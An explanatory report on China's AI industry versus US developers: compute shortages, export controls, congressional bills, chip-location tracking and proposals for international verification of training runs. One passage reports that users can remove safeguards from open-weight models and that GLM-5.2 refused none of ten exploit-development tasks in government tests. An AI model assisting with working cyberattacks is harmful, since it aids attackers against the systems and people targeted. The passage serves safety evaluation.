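China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to an October 2026 report by Epoch AI. The companies earn money from consumer apps, access to models, services for businesses and governments, licences and, indirectly, cloud computing and advertising. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was $105 million. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

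Low prices explain part of the gap. More than 1,100 language models compete in China, and DeepSeek's and Tencent's chatbots are free. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the Chinese AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. A shortage of chips also limits revenue, because it restricts how many answers a company can produce and sell.

Revenue pays for computing power. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that computing made up over half of all costs at Anthropic, Zhipu and the Chinese start-up MiniMax, and that total spending was two to three times revenue. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 95 times Zhipu's revenue for all of 2025.

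China's internet giants can draw on money from their other businesses, so their main problem is finding enough chips to buy. Alibaba's capital spending reached 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the same quarter, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

### More chips or better methods

People who have studied the gap disagree about how much computing power matters. Qian argues that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back, and that China's electricity, data and researchers can't make up for the shortage. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence credits China's progress to growing expertise and to researchers' skill at fitting models to Chinese hardware, and thinks this raises questions about how useful US export controls are. Cunningham takes a middle position, arguing that the controls slow Chinese developers and raise their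 costs but increasingly affect how they design models rather than whether they can build them.

DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, is the best-known example of getting more out of limited hardware. DeepSeek reported training it in under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia had designed for China. Each token passes through only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers and wrote code that let the chips keep calculating while data travelled over the slow links. It put the cost of the official training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

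A month later DeepSeek released R1, which added reinforcement learning to V3. On Epoch AI's scale, R1 scored between OpenAI's o1-mini, then four months old, and o1, then one month old. The table compares R1's training with that of other models. The figures for Kimi K3 come from Cunningham's assumptions and scaling01's early score, and Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Capability score |
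|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | about 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 155.5 |

R1 slightly outscored Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the training compute. This is strong evidence that methods matter, because more chips alone did not give xAI a clear lead. The comparison somewhat favours R1, since R1 reasons at length before answering and the tested version of Grok 3 may not have done so. GPT-5 scored 11 points higher than Grok 3 with less than a fifth of the training compute, so American developers have also become much more efficient.

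The Chinese models of 2026 are a less clear test of whether good methods can make up for scarce chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so training it takes little computation for a model of its size. But the traces that Unemployment Labs found in its parameters suggest that training began on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and its training data probably included some of Claude's output. K3 therefore shows what skilled researchers can do with fewer chips than their rivals, but it is weak evidence of how they would manage without American chips and models.

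LongCat comes closer to that situation, because Meituan says it trained the model entirely on Chinese chips. Its engineers adapted the design to the hardware by limiting how much earlier text the model examines at each step, and by storing common patterns in a block of 135 billion parameters so that the model can look them up instead of calculating them. The model works but performs well below the leading ones. Meituan has less experience in AI than DeepSeek or Moonshot, so the chips may not be the only reason.

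#### Why efficiency also helps the leaders

Suppose an American developer has ten times as much computing power as a Chinese one, and the Chinese developer finds a method that triples what each chip can achieve. If it keeps the method secret, the American lead falls from tenfold to about threefold. If it publishes the method and the American developer adopts it, the lead returns to tenfold, and both can train better models than before.

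DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' parameters and many of their methods, while the leading American companies keep most of theirs private. Open publication helps Chinese developers learn from one another, but it also gives the same ideas to American companies, which have more chips to use them on. Some advances do favour companies with fewer chips. For example, code that hides the delays of a slow network helps a developer with fast links less. Followers also save effort because the leaders have already shown which approaches work.

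Better methods help most in reaching a fixed level of ability. GPT-4's training used about five times as much computation as R1's, yet R1 is the better model. A company with few chips can therefore reach last year's level even if it can't be the first to reach this year's. This fits the record since 2023, in which American models have always led and Chinese models have rarely been more than a year behind.

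#### Researchers

Talent partly depends on chips too. Qian reports that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American ones in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned from the US, but they seem to be exceptions.

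Leading Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones, according to Qian, and their researchers have less computing power for trying out ideas. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Its results show that a small team can do a great deal, though it could presumably do more with more chips.

#### When text runs short

A shortage of good text reduces the value of extra chips in pre-training. With 35 trillion tokens, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP trains a model that uses 480 billion parameters per token. If a developer has ten times the computing power but no more text, it has to make the model ten times as large or repeat text, and both improve the model less than new text would. American and Chinese developers use largely the same public web text, so the shortage reduces the advantage of having more chips.

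In post-training, by contrast, companies can use chips to produce the data, so those with few chips have stronger reasons to buy it or to distil other companies' models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that American firms are helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models. As post-training becomes a larger part of AI development, a shortage of text is likely to increase the advantage of having chips.

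### After the November 2026 rule

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Chinese suppliers, according to four people with knowledge of the plans who spoke to Reuters. AsiaOne published the 2 December report as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The companies have not decided how much to move, because they don't yet know how strictly the US will enforce the rule on remote access.

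Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It may now shift as much as half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers, and most of the rest if it loses access altogether. Huawei is likely to remain its largest Chinese supplier, and Enflame, a chip designer that Tencent backs, may also get more orders. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware abroad, and it intends to buy more from its own chip subsidiary, T-Head. ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

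The same money will buy much less computing power in Huawei's chips than in Nvidia's. If Tencent spent 15 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion) on Huawei's 950DT at the raised price of $32,000, it would get about 69,000 chips, or 35,000 H100e. The same sum would buy 55,000 of Nvidia's B300s at $40,000 each, or about 140,000 H100e by their 8-bit speed. Tencent might not be able to buy that many Huawei chips, since 69,000 would be more than a fifth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

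Supply is also getting tighter. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to The Straits Times. TSMC has suspended some orders for advanced chips from Chinese designers after the new US rules closed a route that had let some of them avoid individual licences. It is generally steering these customers towards much older 28 and 40 nm processes. This could hurt the Chinese designers that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance hope will replace Nvidia.

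Three of Reuters' sources expect AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expects Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the next versions of the company's models. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts for data centre capacity. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance.

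Smaller companies are more exposed. Reuters reported in November that Zhipu had fallen behind schedule on its next main model, and that Moonshot had warned that losing access to foreign data centres could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax own few data centres and may have to rent chips from Alibaba or Tencent, which compete with them. Huawei's large systems are hardly an alternative, since one CloudMatrix 384 costs about $8 million.

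Test results cannot yet show the rule's effect, because companies trained the models now on sale before it came into force. If Moonshot's release cycle did lengthen by six months, the leading models would gain about 7 points on Epoch AI's scale in that time at the earlier pace of progress, which is roughly the whole Chinese lag at the end of 2025. The effect could be smaller, since US officials may grant licences and developers will use their remaining Nvidia chips for the most important training runs. Earlier forecasts by Lea and other analysts that the gap would shrink did not account for the rule.

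### Hacking, automated research and safeguards

Among fields with military uses, hacking has the best public evidence of a lag. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint British and American test, found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest leading models. On one set of narrower tasks, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. These tests measure what a model can do, so they don't show how much a chip shortage would restrict a military that used it. Running a finished model for a few thousand specialists takes far fewer chips than training one.

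The lag gives companies and governments with access to the strongest closed models some time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use an open-weight model to exploit them. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, users can remove its safeguards. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing a working attack. It also answered more of the sensitive questions about biology than the American models did. These results don't show that the weaker safeguards are linked to a shortage of chips.

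AI-assisted research could narrow the gap or widen it. Kimi K3 was among the best models at writing kernels, the small programs that control how a chip carries out its calculations. Faster kernels let a developer run more experiments on the same hardware, which is especially useful to a company that can't get more chips. But AI systems that do research need chips to run on, and more chips to test their ideas. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said their models already speed up their research. If models take over more of that work, a company's progress will depend less on how many researchers it can employ and more on how many chips it can use.

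## The dispute over export controls

Supporters and critics of US export controls agree that Chinese AI developers are short of chips. Supporters want to prolong the shortage because they think it preserves an American lead. Critics, led by Nvidia, think the controls drive Chinese companies to Huawei and so strengthen a competitor. Congress is close to tightening the controls. On 3 December 2026, three bills that would do so cleared the last obstacle to being added to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

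### What supporters expect

McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks computing power is the only part of AI in which the US is clearly ahead. Controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips SMIC can make and how fast those chips are. Controls on chips stop Chinese companies from importing what SMIC can't supply. Together, the controls leave Chinese developers with too little computing power to train and run the best models on a large scale, and the shortage gets worse because their needs grow faster than Chinese chip production.

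Supporters of export controls want an American lead partly for military reasons. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, wants to keep American chips out of AI systems that serve China's armed forces and intelligence agencies. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, welcomed the November rule on remote access as a way to close "dangerous export control loopholes", according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*.

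The Institute for Progress (IFP) has put numbers on the lead. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) compares the computing power that each country would acquire in 2026, measured in Nvidia B300s. It assumes that American companies produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, that US customers get three-quarters of them, and that China makes 167,000. With no exports and no smuggling, the US would acquire

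(6.89 million × 0.75) ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31 times as much as China

If smugglers diverted 4% of American output to China, the ratio would be

(6.89 million × 0.75) ÷ (167,000 + 6.89 million × 0.04) ≈ 11.7

China makes so few chips that even a small amount of smuggling cuts the American lead by more than 60%. Legal sales would cut it further. If the US allowed Nvidia to sell China the B30A, a proposed Blackwell chip with half the speed at half the price, IFP expects the lead to fall to about four times. In IFP's most extreme scenario, where every American chip company sells freely to China, China would acquire slightly more than the US.

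These ratios leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese production has also turned out higher than IFP assumed. IFP assumed the equivalent of 167,000 B300s, or about 635,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), but Chinese designers will make about 1.1 million H100e this year.

### What critics expect

Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. On this view, Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei money for research and customers who find the faults in its software. Programmers who once wrote for Nvidia's CUDA learn Huawei's CANN instead, and eventually Huawei can sell its chips and software in other countries too. DeepSeek has already made part of this shift by writing its own programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips and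 advising Huawei on future designs.

Critics also say the controls cost American companies money. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged lawmakers to pass the defence bill without measures that would harm the AI chip industry. Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls, and it now tells investors to expect none. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia's data centre business $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that other customers were waiting for so many chips that total revenue would not suffer. If Kress is right, the controls cost Nvidia little while chips are scarce.

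The effect on American influence is harder to judge, because chip makers and cloud companies have different interests. Selling chips to China keeps Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software. But McGuire argues that Chinese cloud companies with plenty of H200s could build data centres around the world and take customers from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### What 3 million H200s would have added

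When the US agreed in December 2025 to allow H200 sales, McGuire considered a scenario in which Nvidia sold China 3 million of them in 2026. These chips would have supplied as much computing power as 3 million H100s, which is nearly three times what all Chinese designers will make this year and roughly as much as all the AI chips now in China.

McGuire calculated that China could not make that much in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Other figures support this. Even in McGuire's high case, Huawei makes 4 million Ascend 950s in 2027, which comes to

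4 million × 0.51 ≈ 2 million H100e

and Epoch AI expects only about 1 million H100e from Huawei in 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese memory. Divided equally, the H200s would have given Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance 750,000 each. One such share would be about 60% of what SpaceX has at Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

Actual sales never came near 3 million. According to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but none had shipped. If all of them were as fast as an H200, they would still have added the equivalent of about 80% of a year's Chinese production. By November most of the H200s that had left the US were in storage in Hong Kong, because Beijing would not let them in.

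### Would sales have slowed Huawei?

Beijing's refusal to accept American chips is the best available test of the critics' argument, and it partly supports both sides. Chinese officials evidently agree with Nvidia that imports would hold back domestic chipmakers. But because they can block those imports, the US can't count on slowing Huawei by offering to sell more.

McGuire thought that Beijing's earlier limits on the H20 were almost certainly a way to bargain for better chips, and IFP raised the same possibility. That explanation became less convincing when Washington offered a chip six times as fast and Beijing still let in only small numbers. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell, but a wish to protect Huawei is a simpler explanation.

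The controls probably sped up China's investment in its domestic chip industry, though nobody can observe what China would have spent without them. China was already funding the industry long before October 2022. Its national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, with the largest increase coming after the controls. Huawei also began buying chipmaking equipment on a huge scale after 2022, which is hard to explain except as a response to losing its foreign manufacturers.

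More investment has not yet produced many more chips. SMIC's factories are nearly full and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce, so when Tencent or Alibaba moves an order from Nvidia to Huawei, this mainly raises Huawei's prices for now. The extra revenue can fund expansion later, but only if Chinese companies can get the chipmaking machines. Supporters of the controls therefore see restrictions on equipment as essential to restrictions on chips. Nvidia's argument is stronger for software, which Chinese engineers can improve without foreign machines.

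### The bills before Congress

Nvidia led a successful campaign in 2025 to keep an earlier bill, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips, out of the defence package. Reports about Megaspeed and Huang's brief resignation have since turned members of both parties against the company. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders have agreed to include three bills in the defence package this time.

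| Bill | What it would do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict remote access to them | Approved for the final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad | Approved for the final defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Ban sales of key chipmaking machines to all of China, and press allies to do the same | Approved for the final defence bill |
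| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access itself | Passed by the House, but not among the three |

Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, and the president has to sign it. Negotiators had not published the final text by 4 December.

The AI Overwatch Act began as a way for Congress to review individual licences. The version that a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January would require the administration to notify Congress before licensing certain chips for China, and would give Congress 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution. FDD Action compares this to the process for foreign arms sales, in place since 1976. Such a review can be weak, because a president can veto the resolution, and up to 2025 Congress had never stopped an arms sale this way.

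The newer text goes further and bans some sales outright. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent, while Eastland says it would last at least 18 months. President Trump already opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would change little at first. It would mainly prevent a change of policy, such as allowing sales of a slower Blackwell, which Trump suggested in August 2025 he might do.

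Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that the Remote Access Security Act would apply where the Commerce Department finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Act would answer the main legal objection to the November rule, that existing law does not cover rental. Moolenaar and two other committee chairmen also asked for it to be included in the defence bill. The remote access provisions in the AI Overwatch Act may serve part of the same purpose.

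### What allies would have to do

The US can't cut China off from chipmaking machines by itself. China gets most of its immersion lithography machines, the deep-ultraviolet tools that SMIC relies on, from ASML in the Netherlands and some from Nikon in Japan, according to Digital Today. When the US stops its companies from selling or repairing equipment in China, Dutch and Japanese competitors can take over the business, so American toolmakers lose sales and Chinese factories keep running.

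The MATCH Act would ban sales of immersion lithography machines and certain etching tools anywhere in China. It would also restrict exports and technical support to every factory run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office. Listing whole companies makes it harder for them to order a machine for a factory that makes older chips and move it to one that makes AI chips.

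Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. The administration could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, according to ModernAction. If the bill becomes law in December, the deadline would fall in about May 2027, or August with the extension. After that, the US would use its Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims authority over foreign goods that depend on American technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that all of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines do. A company that ignored the rule could face fines or lose access to American parts.

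Restricting repairs may matter as much as restricting sales, because Chinese chipmakers have already stockpiled machines. Lithography tools need constant maintenance from the engineers who build them. FDD Action argues that ending this service could make Huawei's existing machines useless within a few years. The original bill would have banned toolmakers from servicing restricted machines, but negotiators have weakened it to require American permission instead. The effect now depends on how often the US grants it.

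The Netherlands and Japan have good reasons to resist. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, and both countries would be letting the US decide what their companies may sell. China could also retaliate against them. South Korea's interests are more mixed. Samsung and SK Hynix compete with CXMT, so they gain if it can't buy the best tools. But both run memory factories in China, and a countrywide ban would affect those factories unless the US grants exceptions.

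### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would require either location tracking or some way of monitoring inventories. One method of tracking uses the time a message takes to travel. Each chip holds a secret key. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

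greatest possible distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Johor, in southern Malaysia, gets a correct reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It can't be in China, whose nearest point is almost 2,000 kilometres away.

A slow reply proves much less, because an ordinary network fault can cause one. Inspectors therefore need servers fairly close to the data centres they check. The method also can't reliably distinguish neighbouring cities, such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen. If a chip stops replying, its owner may have smuggled it, switched it off or thrown it away. Someone who extracts the key from a chip can fake its replies from anywhere.

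Tracking would still have helped with past smuggling, because regular checks would have revealed within days that thousands of chips had stopped responding. It would do nothing about rental, because a chip in Malaysia responds the same way whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

An industry group that includes Nvidia used to call chip tracking untested and perhaps infeasible. But on 30 November Nvidia said it would require companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are. A tracking requirement could put off buyers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia said the chip had no such functions.

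### Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states

Malaysia and Singapore want American chips, American cloud companies and Chinese customers, and the November rule makes it hard to have all three. Its exemption for American companies also puts local operators at a disadvantage in their own countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider each country's own export controls and how well its government cooperates when deciding on licences, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives governments in the region a reason to police smuggling. The US has also begun to punish individual companies. On 23 November it put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian firms on its Entity List, a trade blacklist.

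The Gulf states have money and energy but few alternatives to American chips. The US planned to sell the United Arab Emirates 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s in 2025. McGuire estimates that these have half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. Huawei can't meet demand at home, let alone replace orders of this size, so for now Gulf governments have to accept American conditions. Their bargaining position would improve if Huawei had chips to spare, an outcome Nvidia warns about.

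### China's position

China's government rejects the security argument. After the November rule, the Foreign Ministry accused the US of "overstretching the concept of national security" and called the measure "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Long-arm jurisdiction means applying one country's laws to companies in another.

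China made a similar complaint in May 2025, when the US warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules. The Commerce Ministry called the warning "unilateral bullying and protectionism" and said it took away other countries' right to develop advanced chips, according to Xinhua's *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"* (2025).

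Chinese experts told the Global Times that the November rule would not curb China's progress in AI, but Tencent, which is subject to the rule, was less confident.

### Minerals and rare earths

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of minerals. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In April 2025 China restricted exports of seven rare earth elements in response to American tariffs, and widened those controls in October. The pressure helped persuade Washington to back down in that year's trade war.

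China suspended the mineral ban and its newest rare earth controls after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in late 2025. Exporters still need ordinary licences, and China still bans sales to the American military, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Rare earth shipments remain far below their earlier level.

The November rule has not yet brought retaliation on this scale. The Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that China would take countermeasures if the US insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later the ministry extended the suspension of the mineral ban by two months, to 27 January 2027. Restoring the ban would end the truce, and Beijing could no longer use the threat of a ban as leverage.

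### China's own controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), developers would need a licence to transfer a model's parameters or private source code abroad if the model passed any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ FLOP of training, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten by some recognised measure. By late October no Chinese model had reached the training threshold, but four, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule that applies only to models trained on "important data", defined as data whose leak could harm national security or the economy.

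The draft would also ban some exports, such as the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source projects could get automatic licences. Computing centres that Chinese companies run abroad could also get them, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Until the list is final, companies have to register such exports in advance. Registration also covers the sale of a Chinese AI company to a foreign owner, a requirement that would have applied to Meta's attempt to buy the start-up Manus.

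The Commerce Ministry says the aim is to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk thinks the government also wants to protect intellectual property and learn what companies are sending abroad. The proposal came a month before the US rule on remote access, so it was not a response to that rule. It would also give China little leverage, since American companies have better models and the draft does not cover models already published. The proposal would hurt Chinese developers most, because they attract foreign users by publishing their models and their next ones will be larger.

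### The Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote access rule took effect. Their third meeting of the year produced no agreement on chips. According to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the two governments promised an action plan for stable relations and more cooperation on AI. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) notes that the Chinese account did not mention chip controls or rare earths.

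Trump seemed to distinguish between the most advanced chips, which he wants to keep from China, and older ones that American companies could keep selling. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls, because other parts of the administration pushed for the latest ones. If the AI Overwatch Act, a bill in Congress, becomes law, Trump could no longer trade Blackwell chips for Chinese concessions while its ban lasts.

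The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December. The trade truce and the pause on China's newest rare earth controls both run out on 10 January 2027, a week after a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers takes office.

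## Proposals for international agreements and shared access

Researchers and governments have made proposals that go beyond export controls. Some would limit or monitor large-scale AI development in every country, including the United States and China, and others would spread computing power and training data more widely. No country has yet accepted a binding international limit on AI training. The Paris Call, a declaration that several governments and AI companies signed in November 2026, has no deadlines or penalties.

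### Why chips are easier to count than software

A government that wants to check on another country's AI developers could try to track their algorithms, data, electricity or chips. Algorithms and data are easy to hide. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a single drive, and people can copy it without a trace. Electricity is harder to hide but has many other uses. AI chips are expensive physical objects, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore base verification on accounting for chips.

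Shavit (2023) worked out an early version of the idea in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a Google DeepMind language model). In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at 14 nm or below, so monitors could in principle record every AI chip where it was made. Shavit compares AI chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, which can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check which they are making. AI chips can likewise train either a harmless model or a dangerous one, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips had been used for as well as how many there were.

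### Declaring, tracing and inspecting chips

Verification would begin with every company or government that has a large cluster declaring where the cluster is, which chips it contains and what they are used for.

Inspectors would then compare the declarations with production records. Shavit proposes tracking each wafer from the factory through cutting and packaging until the finished chip reaches its owner. A directory would list the owner's name with the chip's serial number. If chips disappeared on the way, the last company to hold them would be responsible. Satellite images and electricity records provide a separate check. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). They are unsure about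 sites with 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Next, inspectors would visit a random sample of chips. They would check each serial number, to make sure the owner had not secretly sold the chip, look for signs of tampering and read a log of the chip's past activity. A fairly small sample is enough to catch a large violation. Suppose a company secretly uses 1% of its chips for a banned training run, and each chip saves evidence of its work every ten days on average. After a month, 95% of the chips involved hold some evidence. If inspectors examine n chips, then

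chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.95)ⁿ

which reaches 90% at 242 chips, whether the company owns 50,000 or a million.

Shavit calculated how many inspectors the world would need to catch any training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100 (30 million H100 equivalents in total), the answer was 232, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. If the world now has about 50 million H100 equivalents, the same method gives about 390. The number rises in proportion to the world's computing power and falls as the training limit goes up, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require about 3,900 inspectors.

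### Confirming what the chips ran

To create Shavit's log, software built into the chip takes snapshots of the part of the model in the chip's memory at random moments. It reduces each snapshot to a hash, a short code that practically no other data would produce. The chip keeps the hash, while the developer keeps the snapshot and a transcript of the training run, which includes the data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model.

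An inspector can then pick a few short stretches of the transcript, repeat the training from one saved version to the next and see whether the results match. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. A genuine transcript shows how much computation the run used and what data went into it. To protect trade secrets, the check would take place on a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection.

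This last step is the least developed. Because of small hardware errors, a repeated run never matches the original exactly, which makes forgery possible. Researchers have already fooled an earlier version of the method. AI chips also run other programs, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell these from training.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions: whether the developer did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether anyone has a hidden cluster. A cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering, so inspectors need to answer all four well. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent methods, which they call layers, and think each could eventually answer all four questions.

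| Layer | How it would work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records its own activity | Basic versions exist, but a skilled attacker could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs new analysis methods and probably new devices |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Needs research on predicting power use and spotting forged records |
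| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use |

The three layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, but it is hard to say how well they would work, because a government running a secret project would choose loyal staff and could threaten their families. The technical layers should provide firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that countries could evade them until research has advanced considerably.

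### Draft treaties and their thresholds

Campaigners were drafting treaties within months of Shavit's paper. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed elements from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a much more detailed draft in 2025. The American institute considers superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) likely to cause human extinction, and the agreement would stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades.

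| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

People could keep using existing models, but all the recent leading ones took much more computation to train than the draft would allow for new models. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the limit, Meituan's LongCat ten times and Moonshot's Kimi K3 roughly 22 times. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it.

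Any set of chips with more than 16 H100e of computing power, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored data centre. At half its rated 8-bit speed, a cluster of exactly that size would reach the limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5) ≈ 63 million seconds

or two years. The same calculation gives the times below. The deadlines are Scher and colleagues' targets for finding and registering each size of cluster, and they roughly match the time that a cheat would need.

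| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 H100e | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100e | 117 days | Day 100 |
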